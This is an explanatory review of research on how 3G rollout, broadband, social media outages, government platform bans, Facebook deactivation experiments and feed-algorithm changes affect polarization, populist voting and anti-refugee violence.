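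These effects are large, but they partly reflect who stayed at home. Turnout fell by 2 points, and the populists gained 2.5 points as a share of all registered voters. That is less than their gain as a share of votes cast, partly because about a third of registered voters did not vote and partly because turnout fell. Guriev and colleagues conclude that 3G did lead some people to change their vote.

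The survey results make the European election results harder to explain. In Europe as a whole, 3G had essentially no effect on approval of the government, and only rural residents became more critical. Voters can switch parties without losing faith in the courts or the honesty of elections, so votes can change even when these attitudes do not. But something other than 3G may have helped populists in the same districts at the same time. Guriev and colleagues could not use lightning to test this possibility, because it does not predict the spread of 3G in Europe.

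The Greens and the non-populist opposition in general gained nothing, although disillusionment with the government should have helped every opposition party. Populists who were in power lost votes like any other incumbent. Guriev and colleagues suggest that simple messages attacking the elite may be well suited to social media, but acknowledge that 3G may simply have arrived when voters were becoming more receptive to populism.

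Guriev and colleagues cite earlier studies of fixed broadband in Germany (by Falck, Gold and Heblich), the United Kingdom and Italy that found a different effect. Before social media took off, broadband in these countries seems to have drawn people away from politics and towards entertainment. Turnout fell, but no party gained much. In Italy, broadband began to help the populist Five Star Movement only from about 2008. An estimate of the internet's political effect made in 2005 would therefore have been a poor guide to its effect ten years later, even in the same country.

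Incumbents have tended to lose votes outside Europe too. Guriev and colleagues cite studies in which faster internet helped end a 40-year monopoly on power in Malaysia and moved votes away from the ruling party in South Africa. In *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-income Democracies*, Yeandle (2025) found that mobile internet reduced the advantage of incumbents in Malawi, and that polling stations had fewer visible irregularities as it spread. A ruling party that can no longer get away with cheating can do worse in the official results without any change in what voters want.

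Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025) summarize this research in *Mobile Broadband Accountability, Populism, and Misinformation*. They credit mobile broadband with making governments more accountable, but also blame it for strengthening populists, widening partisan divides and leading people to consume more misinformation.

### Partisan hostility in the United States

In a two-party system, the internet could push people in opposite directions. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar studied its effect on affective polarization in *The Hostile Audience* (2017), using differences between states' right-of-way rules for laying cable. They had survey answers from 114,803 supporters of the two main parties in 2004 and 2008. They measured hostility by comparing how people rated their own party's presidential candidate and the opponent, on a scale where 0.5 means equal ratings and 1 means the widest possible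 gap in favour of their own.

The average score was 0.65. Lelkes and colleagues estimate that it would have been about 0.67, or about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, if every state had adopted the least restrictive rules. People with little interest in politics were affected as much as those who followed it closely.

The main weakness is that the rules vary only between states, which leaves effectively 48 observations. Lelkes and colleagues checked that the rules were unrelated to a state's income, its ideology or the party of its governor. They also repeated the analysis using terrain instead of the rules, since laying cable costs more on steep ground. They again found that broadband increased hostility, but the effect was only half to two-thirds as large.

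They suspect that partisan news was responsible. In 2004, households with broadband visited partisan websites about twice as often as those with dial-up. But the households in this comparison chose their own connections, and those that paid for broadband may already have been more interested in such sites.

Melnikov (2023), in *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, studied the spread of 3G using a sample of 1.77 million Americans in 31,499 ZIP codes between 2008 and 2017. In counties that Barack Obama had won by at least 30 points in 2008, the arrival of 3G raised the share of residents calling themselves liberal by 1.3 percentage points and lowered the share calling themselves conservative by 1.6. In counties he had lost by at least 30 points, the share calling themselves conservative rose by half a point, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

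The effects look bigger when Melnikov groups people by party instead of by county. The share of liberals rose by 5.1 points among Democrats and fell by 3.5 points among Republicans. But 3G may also have led people to change party, and that alone could move these averages.

Answers to questions about specific policies, from a separate survey, show a clearer split. The table gives the effect of going from no 3G to full coverage in counties that leaned towards either party by at least 10 points. It also includes Republican candidates' vote share in contested US House elections.

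| Outcome, in percentage points | Democratic-leaning counties | Republican-leaning counties |
|---|---|---|
| Support for gay marriage | +3.7 | −3.3 |
| Support for always allowing abortion | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| Support for repealing Obama's health-care law | −5.3 | +2.7* |
| Support for more border security | −2.9 | +1.7 |
| Republican share of the House vote | −2.6* | +4.5 |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

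On gay marriage, the shifts in the two groups of counties would nearly cancel out in a national average, so a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that 3G had little effect. A study of AI assistants that reports only the average change in users' views could miss opposing shifts in the same way.

The results for Republican areas are less certain than they appear in the table. When Melnikov followed these counties year by year, residents did not become more conservative after 3G arrived, and in later years they became more liberal. Melnikov attributes this to the internet amplifying reactions to whoever holds power. Residents of Republican counties became more conservative in 2008–2009, when Obama took office, and less conservative in 2016–2017, when Trump took office.

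3G added 4.5 points to the Republican vote in places where it barely changed how people described their politics, which is also odd. Melnikov points out that older people vote more and that 3G affected them more, which may explain part of the gap.

Melnikov calculates persuasion rates of about 11% in Democratic-leaning counties and 13% in Republican-leaning ones, assuming that nobody passes on what they see. These rates are probably too high because they average only the outcomes with statistically significant effects.

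### Why the least connected polarized most

*Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) found that polarization grew more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group was much less likely to be online. If the internet were the main cause of polarization, we might expect the opposite, with the heaviest users polarizing most. The paper combined eight measures of polarization into an index, and seven of the eight also rose more in the older group. The data cover 1996 to 2016, according to Brown University (2017), where Shapiro worked. In an earlier version of the analysis, which ended in 2012, polarization had grown six times as much in the older group, according to *Don't blame the web for the growing political divide*, a summary from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

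Voting in 2016 followed a similar pattern. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* finds that, relative to the trend for Republican candidates, Trump did better among the groups least active online.

Melnikov accepts that older Americans polarized most, and finds that 3G mainly polarized people over 40. Younger people became more liberal wherever they lived. The two studies can both be right if the internet has a stronger effect on each older user. Suppose that internet use rises by 80 percentage points among the young and 40 among the old, and that going online raises a person's polarization score by 0.1 if they are young and 0.3 if they are old. The average score then rises by 0.08 among the young and 0.12 among the old. In this example, the internet causes the whole increase in both groups, and older people polarize more even though their internet use grows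 less.

This explanation has limits, though. With the same invented figures for internet use, a sixfold gap in polarization would require each older user to respond twelve times as strongly as a younger one. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues concede that such differences, or indirect effects on people offline, could hide some of the internet's influence. They argue that these differences or effects would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause of polarization.

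These findings conflict only in part, because a technology can have a real effect without being the main cause of a trend. Boxell and colleagues conclude that the internet explains a small share of the growth in polarization. Melnikov attributes 11.3% of the growth in polarization of political views to 3G, which is compatible with that conclusion. Melnikov's figures for policy preferences (34.8%) and voting (37.7%) are harder to reconcile with it.

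Research on other countries and platforms tends to find some polarizing effect. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that causal studies in established democracies have found that both general internet use and social media use increase polarization. There are exceptions, such as a two-month field experiment in which people who received news from the opposing side on Facebook became less hostile towards the other party.

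### When everyone is connected at once

All of these studies compare people or places with more internet access to those with less, so they can miss equilibrium effects, which reach people with and without access alike. For example, Boxell and colleagues write in the Cato brief that if young people become more polarized online, politicians and media outlets may take more extreme positions, which older people will hear even if they never go online.

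Politicians have adapted to the new technology. Brazil allocates free television time during election campaigns according to each party's size, which left Jair Bolsonaro with almost none in 2018. He campaigned mainly on WhatsApp and won the presidency. His average share of the second-round vote was 40.7% in areas with less than 10% 3G coverage, compared with 63.4% in areas with more than 50% coverage. Guriev and colleagues present this as a correlation, not an estimate of 3G's effect. If Bolsonaro could not have mounted a serious campaign without mobile internet, then mobile internet also changed the choice facing Brazilians who had no phone, and even a perfect estimate of the difference between these areas would miss that effect.

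The Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026), a report of a lecture by Zhuravskaya, one of Guriev's co-authors, notes that mobile broadband has also changed how movements organise. Most people will join a protest only if they expect others to. Guriev and colleagues cite a study by Fergusson and Molina, who found that after Facebook added a language to its interface, protests became more common in countries where that language was widely spoken. They also cite evidence that the spread of VK, a Russian social network, increased both protests and support for the government. An increase in protests therefore does not necessarily mean that the average person has turned against the government.

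Indirect effects can also work against direct ones. Melnikov used browsing records to identify Republican ZIP codes where people had visited many misinformation sites before 3G arrived. After it arrived, residents of these ZIP codes became more conservative. But in Republican ZIP codes where the visitors to such sites lived elsewhere in the county, residents became more liberal, possibly in reaction to their neighbours. Because a county usually contains more than ten ZIP codes, this reaction can outweigh the direct effect in the county's total. A researcher with only county election results could then find that misinformation moved voters to the left, even though the people who read it moved to the right.

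## What social media outages and blocked platforms show

Rollout studies follow people who gain a technology over several years. In an outage, a server fault or a broken cable takes a platform away from people who already use it, usually for a few hours or days. Nobody chooses when an outage happens, so there is less reason to suspect that the affected places were already changing for some other reason.

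The simplest design compares an outcome during the outage with the same outcome just before and after. Because something else may have happened that day, researchers also compare places where many people use the platform with places where few do. Suppose that in normal weeks, a surge of angry posts coincides with 6 extra crimes in high-use towns and 2 in low-use towns, a gap of 4. In outage weeks, a similar surge coincides with 3 extra crimes in high-use towns and 2 in low-use towns, a gap of 1. The outage has then removed three-quarters of the platform's apparent contribution. Economists call this comparison a triple difference.

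### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, used outages to study whether Facebook helped turn hostility towards refugees into violence. About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. In the 2019 working version, whose estimates may differ slightly from the published ones, they analysed 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, including 2,226 cases of damage to refugee homes, 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations and 225 arson attacks.

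They measured online hostility by counting the weekly posts containing the German word for "refugee" on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They measured local exposure as the share of each municipality's residents who had been active on that page, using 39,632 people whose home towns they could find. They then tested whether attacks rose more in highly exposed municipalities when this national count of posts went up. As in the rollout studies, the regression included fixed effects, in this case for each of the 4,466 municipalities and each week.

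Attacks did rise more in those places, with a coefficient of 0.369 (standard error 0.113). Bochum and Hannover, for example, are about one standard deviation (SD) apart in their use of the AfD page. Between a week with few refugee posts (one SD below average) and a week with many (one SD above), the estimated increase in attacks was larger in the more exposed city by 0.013 per 10,000 asylum seekers, about 35% of the average weekly rate. The AfD's share of the vote did not predict larger increases once Müller and Schwarz had accounted for use of its page. That suggests they were measuring more than local support for the party, although people who post on a party's page are probably more committed than people who only vote for it.

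They then looked at two kinds of outage. The first was local internet failures lasting at least a day, which affected 313 combinations of municipality and week. Residents posted and commented less on the AfD page during these failures, so mobile phones did not fully make up for the lost connection. The second was eight large nationwide Facebook outages. The table shows the normal link between online hostility and attacks in more exposed places, and how much it changed during an outage. Standard errors are in brackets.

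| Type of outage | Normal link | Change during outage |
|---|---|---|
| Local internet failure | 0.369 (0.113) | −2.037 (0.825) |
| Local internet failure, all controls | 0.285 (0.099) | −2.107 (0.830) |
| National Facebook outage | 0.398 (0.121) | −0.327 (0.185) |
| National Facebook outage, all controls | 0.320 (0.107) | −0.386 (0.189) |

The estimated change during Facebook outages is close to the size of the normal link, with the opposite sign, which is what we would expect if outages removed the link completely. Attacks overall were also about 40% below average in weeks with Facebook outages, and about 70% below average during local internet failures.

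The estimates for internet failures are too large to take literally. They are more than five times the size of the link, but an outage should at most remove it. Müller and Schwarz suggest that local failures have larger effects because they cut people off completely and because they vary within each municipality. But the data contain only one attack for every 149 municipality-weeks, so at the average rate about two attacks would be expected in 313 of them. That is too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. When Müller and Schwarz assigned the internet failures to random places and weeks 500 times, 97% of the random sets gave a weaker result than the real one, compared with 95% for Facebook outages. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one.

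The timing is also a little odd, because each Facebook outage peaked on a single day but the 40% drop in attacks is an average over the whole week.

### What the critics said

An earlier draft drew heavy criticism in August 2018, after *The New York Times* reported that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) that this figure described differences between municipalities, not Facebook's overall importance. The researchers had also told the newspaper that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence, and Cowen thought they should have led with that.

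Cowen and the technology analyst Ben Thompson also disliked the draft's measure of general Facebook use, which was based on Nutella's German page. Müller and Schwarz could locate only 21,915 of the page's users, or about five per municipality. Nieman Lab's *Is there really data that heavy Facebook use caused…erm, is correlated with…erm* (2018) was less critical of the measure. In an interview for *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany* (Tidey, 2018), Schwarz replied that he and Müller would have used municipal data on Facebook use if any had existed, and that activity on the Nutella page was unrelated to far-right activity. The 2019 version relies mainly on the AfD page, and the Nutella measure gives similar results.

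A more serious worry is that the news may drive both posts and attacks. Both rose sharply after the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. The week fixed effects absorb the nationwide effect of such events, but they don't help if the same news provokes more violence in towns with more far-right activists. The outages are most useful here, because a town has just as many activists when Facebook is down.

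Even if outages do reduce attacks, we still need to know why. Cowen doubted that racist feelings would fade because people lost Facebook for a few days. He thought it more likely that people used Facebook to organise attacks, as they might once have used the telephone. Müller and Schwarz found no statistically significant link between online hostility and incidents at demonstrations, which take organising. This is only weak evidence against Cowen's explanation, because the estimate for demonstrations was less precise than the one for property damage but about as large, relative to how common each type of incident was.

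Later work by the same researchers supports Cowen's explanation. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied a 2017 German law (NetzDG) that allows fines of up to €50 million for platforms that fail to remove hateful posts promptly. They estimate that the law reduced attacks on refugees by 1% for every standard deviation of local exposure to the AfD's Facebook page. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals. In a survey that followed the same people over time, active social media users did not become more favourable towards refugees relative to non-users. The survey could have missed a small change in attitudes, but the law seems to have reduced violence mainly by means other than changing attitudes.

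The German outage study therefore measures violent behaviour and shows little about attitudes. People who would have attacked a refugee home may have been just as hostile during an outage but unable to find accomplices. They may also have missed the post that would have provoked them that week.

### What people read when Facebook fails

Outages can show more directly what people pay attention to, because websites record every visit. On 21 October 2013, Facebook users in Western Europe could not post or comment for about four hours in the early morning. Sismeiro and Mahmood (2017), in *Competitive Versus Complementary Effects in Online Social Networks and News Consumption*, studied hourly traffic to a large news site before, during and after the outage. The number of visitors fell by 38% and views of its content pages by 44%. Two smaller news sites in the same country also lost traffic, but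 online shops and technology blogs did not, so a general drop in internet use is an unlikely explanation.

During the outage, the site lost more visits from search engines and from people who typed in its address or used a bookmark than from links on Facebook. Sismeiro and Mahmood think that conversations on Facebook prompt people to look for news elsewhere, so a publisher that counts only clicks from Facebook will underestimate Facebook's influence. People who did visit during the outage read more articles each and looked at the home page less. This was partly because Facebook tends to bring in people who read less, but individual visitors also read more than they usually did.

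The outage of 4 October 2021 seems to have had the opposite effect. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by Meta, went down worldwide for about six hours. Chartbeat's *How the longest Facebook outage since 2008 affected the way readers found…* reports data from publishers that use the company's analytics software. A few hours into the outage, total traffic was 38% higher than at the same time a week earlier. Direct visits to news sites rose by 28% and visits from search engines by 52%. Some of these readers wanted to know what had happened to Facebook, but stories about the company made up only about 13% of page views. Without them, traffic would still have been up by about 20%.

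The most likely explanation for the difference is that Facebook was only partly broken in 2013. People could not post or comment, but they could still spend time on the site without coming across fresh news or discussing it. In 2021 the whole site was down, so they had to find something else to do.

An episode in Australia supports this explanation. In February 2021 Facebook stopped news organisations there from posting, but otherwise worked normally. About four days later, traffic to Australian news sites from within the country was down by 33%, according to Chartbeat. People apparently kept using Facebook and read less news. The comparison is imperfect because the 2013 study covers three sites in one country, while Chartbeat's figures cover a large network of publishers and use only the previous week as a baseline. Still, removing news from a platform seems to have quite a different effect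 from removing the platform itself.

### Where the time went, and whether it came back

Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, tracked minute by minute how people in the United States and Spain used their devices during the 2021 outage. Other social media and messaging services gained the most time. People also turned to streaming, calls and news, to different extents in the two countries. They spent a substantial share of the lost time off their devices, especially in the United States. Almost all the switching came from people who already used an alternative.

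This outage also shows what people do when everyone loses WhatsApp at once, which studies of individual users cannot easily show. Someone who quits alone loses contact with friends who stay, whereas in an outage everyone has to find another way to talk, so their choices are closer to those they would make if the service really disappeared.

Some of the change lasted. Among people who had used Meta's services most heavily, the share of time they spent on them fell further over the next four weeks. Valet suggests that people stick with familiar services partly because they know little about the alternatives, and that the outage gave them a reason to find out. If so, these heavy users may have learned of a better way to get what they already wanted. Heavy users also tend to drift back towards average use on their own, so any comparison over time has to rule this out as the explanation.

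### When a government blocks a platform

Government blocks can last much longer than accidental outages, which should give attitudes more time to change. On 30 August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a nationwide block of X, formerly Twitter, after the company refused to remove accounts accused of spreading misinformation and then failed to name a legal representative in the country. About 40 million people used X in Brazil. The ban lasted 39 days and ended when the company complied.

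Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, followed 7,471 politically engaged Brazilian users from June to December 2024 and estimated their politics from the news sites they had shared. Posting fell sharply during Brazil's ban on X but did not stop, because people could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which made them appear to be in another country. During the ban, right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active as left-leaning ones, after adjusting for each user's earlier activity. Three months after the ban ended, political activity on X was still more conservative than before, and 9% of the users had never returned. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not collect data from deleted accounts.

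The mix of posts on X could have shifted this far to the right without anyone changing their mind, because people on the left were more likely to leave. The shift therefore doesn't show that Brazilians themselves moved to the right. No published study seems to have measured users' political attitudes before and after the ban.

Even a good survey would have trouble separating the effect of losing X from the effect of people's reactions to the ban. On the day of the order, a right-wing congressman urged people not to vote for politicians who did not respect free speech, according to ABC News' *On the first day without X, many Brazilians say they feel disconnected*. Gazeta do Povo's *Brazilians see political motivation behind X shutdown, survey shows* reports a poll in which 55.1% of respondents called the block an abuse of power and 44% called it justified. If users trusted the courts less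 by October, the reason might have been what they no longer saw on X or their anger at losing it.

People also decide whether to obey a ban, and in Brazil that decision depended on their politics. But *Echo Chambers After the Ban*, a presentation on the Brazilian case, reports that Golovchenko (2022) found no partisan difference in compliance when Ukraine blocked the Russian network VK in 2017. Where compliance does vary with politics, comparing people who stopped using a platform with people who kept using it reintroduces self-selection.

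Governments also don't time bans at random. Ventura and colleagues note that India and Nepal have blocked platforms during political turmoil, and the turmoil itself could easily change attitudes while a block is in place. An outage caused by a server fault, by contrast, carries no political message, and users don't have to decide whether to comply with it.

### Why short outages reveal little about preferences

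What people read, which services they use and whether they can organise a group can change within hours, but settled preferences probably change much more slowly. Suppose that years of using a platform have raised support for some policy among its users by 10 percentage points, and that half of this effect would wear off after six months without the platform. A six-hour outage would then lower support by about 0.01 points, which even a survey of a million people could not detect. A 39-day ban would lower it by about 1.4 points. A large survey might detect that, but in Brazil it would be hard to separate from people's reactions to the ban.

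If the 10-point effect were permanent, neither interruption would reduce it, and the outage would produce the same result as if the platform had never influenced anyone. Outages of AI assistants have the same problem. Researchers can arrange longer absences by paying people to stay off a platform, and can survey them before and after, but they will also miss any influence that remains after people leave.

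## What randomised deactivation and feed changes add

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who use a platform and pay a randomly chosen group to stay off it. Because the choice is random, researchers don't need to assume parallel trends or that lightning affects attitudes only through phones. This makes such experiments a useful check on rollout studies, but they measure something slightly different. A rollout or an outage affects everyone in a place at once, whereas participants in a deactivation experiment leave the platform while their friends, local newspapers and politicians stay online.

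Participants are also volunteers who will give up the platform for the payment offered. For the largest such experiment, Meta invited 10.6 million American Facebook users, and only 52,821 (0.5%) agreed to take part and deactivate their accounts. The results exclude people who would refuse to go a month without Facebook, and Facebook may affect them differently.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied Americans in the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. They asked each participant for the lowest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for those four weeks. A computer then drew an offer, nearly always $102 or nothing. The comparison covers the 1,661 people who would have accepted less than $102, of whom 580 got the offer and 1,081 did not. The researchers regularly checked everyone's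 public profile pages and found the paid group's accounts inactive in 90% of checks, against 2% for the others.

Deactivation lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD. On policy issues, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank about 8%, from 1.47 SD to 1.35 SD. Affective polarization also fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The index result is weaker than it looks because the largest of its seven components measures what people read instead of what they think. It records how often they saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view rather than the other party's. Without this component, the estimate is smaller and no longer significant at the 5% level. The effect on policy views is more robust, since it remains significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

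People who left Facebook also knew less about current events. They spent eight fewer minutes a day on news and did slightly worse on a quiz about recent stories. Other deactivation experiments have also found lower news knowledge, including the one reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*.

The 2018 experiment is unusual in measuring a preference as well as attitudes. Before and after the four weeks, Allcott and colleagues asked participants how much they would want to be paid to go another four weeks without Facebook. Deactivation lowered that amount by up to 14%. About a month after the experiment, people who had deactivated reported using the Facebook app 23% less than the others. However, among iPhone users who copied their usage figure from their phone's settings, the difference was only 8% and could have been due to chance. Deactivation may have broken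 a habit, or people may have learned that they enjoyed life without Facebook more than they had expected, and the drop in the payment they wanted is consistent with either explanation.

### A larger experiment in 2020

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta to run a similar but much larger experiment. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. The one-week break made the two groups' experiences more alike, but it means the experiment measures the effect of only five extra weeks away.

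Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.062 to almost zero. The reduction was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes. For polarization on policy issues and for belief in the legitimacy of the election, the intervals exclude changes of more than 0.04 SD in either direction. Leaving Instagram had similarly small effects. The clearest change was in political participation, which fell by 0.17 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.09 SD among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change detectably.

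The estimate for votes is harder to dismiss. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to Trump losing about 1.2 percentage points of the two-party vote in the sample. This effect narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. They also note, as a reason for doubt, that participants' opinions of Trump hardly moved, and that a change that small would normally go with a shift of only about 0.008 in the vote score.

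Meta paid for the study and employed some of its authors. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

### An unexpected result in Bosnia

Leaving social media does not always make people less hostile. In July 2019, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues ran an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide (*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, 2021). People who left Facebook that week had 0.24 SD lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed. The researchers had expected leaving to improve regard for other groups, because people who left would see fewer divisive posts.

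One possible reason is that people spent more time with friends and family after deactivating Facebook, the change they reported most often. In a town where almost everyone belongs to the same group, Facebook may be one of the few places where people hear from other groups. Asimovic and colleagues found that the effect came almost entirely from the less diverse towns, but they decided to test this after seeing the main result.

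The experiment was also small, and only 353 of the 521 people the researchers contacted after assigning them to groups finished it. More people dropped out of the group that had to deactivate, so those who remained may have differed from the control group in ways the researchers did not measure. The 95% interval for the main effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.45 SD. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) later repeated the test in Cyprus, in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*. According to FORRT's replication record, *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, they could not rule out that deactivation had no effect there.

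In the United States too, it matters what people use in place of a platform, and researchers disagree about what that is. In 2018, people who left Facebook reported spending less time on other social media. In 2020, tracking software on some participants' devices recorded about eight more minutes a day on other social apps. Software is more reliable than memory, but the 2018 participants had a reason to avoid other apps, because logging in to one with their Facebook account would have reactivated that account.

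### Changing the feed instead of removing it

Researchers can also leave people on a platform and change what they see. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises three such experiments that academics and Meta ran during the 2020 election. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), participants saw the newest posts first instead of the ones the algorithm chose. In another, Facebook hid all reshared content. The last, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. None of the three experiments detectably changed polarization.

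A feed change can show no overall effect because its separate effects cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. If the first change made people less hostile and the second made them more hostile, average hostility might not change.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) avoided some of this problem by changing the ranking of one kind of content. Its 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and moved political posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down before the feed appeared on screen. This meant the researchers did not need X's cooperation. Over ten days, the reranking changed how participants felt towards the opposing party by about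 2 points on a 100-point scale, with people who saw less hostility becoming warmer and those who saw more becoming colder.

Removing political advertising had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, belief in the election's legitimacy or political participation. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced political adverts with other adverts for some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users they studied in the six weeks before the 2020 election. The confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on these outcomes.

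But only about a quarter of the presidential adverts that Facebook users saw aimed to persuade, while almost half asked for money. Campaigns also showed their adverts mostly to their own supporters. Users in the Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political adverts a week, but half saw about nine or fewer. So although the experiment is good evidence about the adverts that campaigns bought in 2020, it is poor evidence about what adverts could do if campaigns aimed them at the other side's supporters.

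### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of the experiments at Meta took something away from people who were already used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing the algorithm. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers asked 4,965 active American users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned each to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

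People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off made almost no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
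| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), while switching it off moved them 0.02 SD in the same direction. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the second figure would have been about −0.12. The difference between 0.02 and −0.12 is almost three times its standard error, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

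Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts explain much of it. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so they still saw posts from them.

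However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. The 24% who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who reject a default setting may also react differently to a feed in ways that survey questions don't capture. A better test would switch the algorithm on for some people and later switch it off for a random half of them.

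### Why rollouts find more than withdrawals

Gaining full 3G coverage lowered confidence in government by about 0.13 standard deviations, and the expansion of 3G in Europe reduced ruling parties' vote share by several percentage points. Yet leaving Facebook for five weeks in 2020 hardly changed attitudes. Rollout studies may overestimate effects, but both results could be right for several reasons.

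Rollout studies measure the combined effect of everything mobile internet brought, but a person who leaves Facebook gives up only one part of it. In 2020, people in the control group reported getting political information about 26 times a week from the other sources the survey listed, such as television and online news. Leaving Facebook reduced this by only about one time a week. People may misremember how often they got information, but these figures suggest that those who stay off Facebook still get most of their political information.

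Effects may build up over periods longer than five weeks, but lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because ten days of reranked posts and seven weeks of X's algorithm were enough to change some attitudes. If Facebook kept adding 0.031 SD to affective polarization every five weeks, it would add about 0.3 SD in a year. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by only about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Unless something else was pushing strongly in the opposite direction, any effect of this size must level off quickly.

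Like an outage, a withdrawal experiment does not detect influence that remains after people leave a platform. If years on the platform had shifted attitudes by 0.13 SD and a tenth of that shift wore off in five weeks, attitudes would move back by only 0.013 SD. The standard error for affective polarization in the 2020 Facebook experiment was about 0.016 SD, so an experiment of that size would probably not detect the change.

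The results from X are the best evidence for persistence, but they mainly show that exposure persists, because people keep seeing the accounts they followed. Continued exposure could explain why switching off an algorithm has no effect, but not why leaving Facebook altogether had so little effect on polarization in 2020, since people who left also stopped seeing the accounts they followed there. That small effect would require the attitudes themselves to persist, which no experiment has shown directly.

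Allcott and colleagues suggest that losing Facebook made little difference in 2020 because Americans heard so much about politics elsewhere. In support of this, leaving Facebook before the quieter 2018 midterms reduced polarization on policy issues by 0.10 SD, whereas the 2020 results rule out an effect even half that large. But the two surveys asked about different issues, and the 2018 sample was much smaller. The European results for 3G also show that media can have effects during elections.

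The deactivation, feed and advertising experiments with Meta all took place in one country during one unusually tense election. Their many null results therefore amount to only one test of whether these platforms matter in such a setting, and we have hardly any tests of whether they matter in others.

Experiments often measure affective polarization, while many rollout studies measure votes or confidence in government. The choice of outcome matters because X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues but not party loyalty or affective polarization. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

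The 2020 deactivation experiment measured belief in the legitimacy of the election, which is close to confidence in government, and found no effect. This conflicts less with the 3G results than it seems to, because the effect of 3G on confidence in government was also too small to distinguish from zero where the press was relatively free, as it is in the United States. The larger effects came from countries where the internet carried criticism that the press could not, and researchers have run few deactivation experiments in such places. Press freedom does not reconcile the deactivation results with the American rollout studies, which found that broadband and 3G increased polarization.

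**Publication bias.** Journals may be more willing to publish a rollout study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, and researchers who work with existing data can try many regressions before choosing one. These problems are smaller in the large experiments, because the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their null results. Small experiments are more exposed, and the failure to replicate the Bosnian result in Cyprus would fit with chance having exaggerated the original. There seems to be no direct test of how much publication bias inflates the rollout estimates. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the X experiment was also preregistered and did find an effect.

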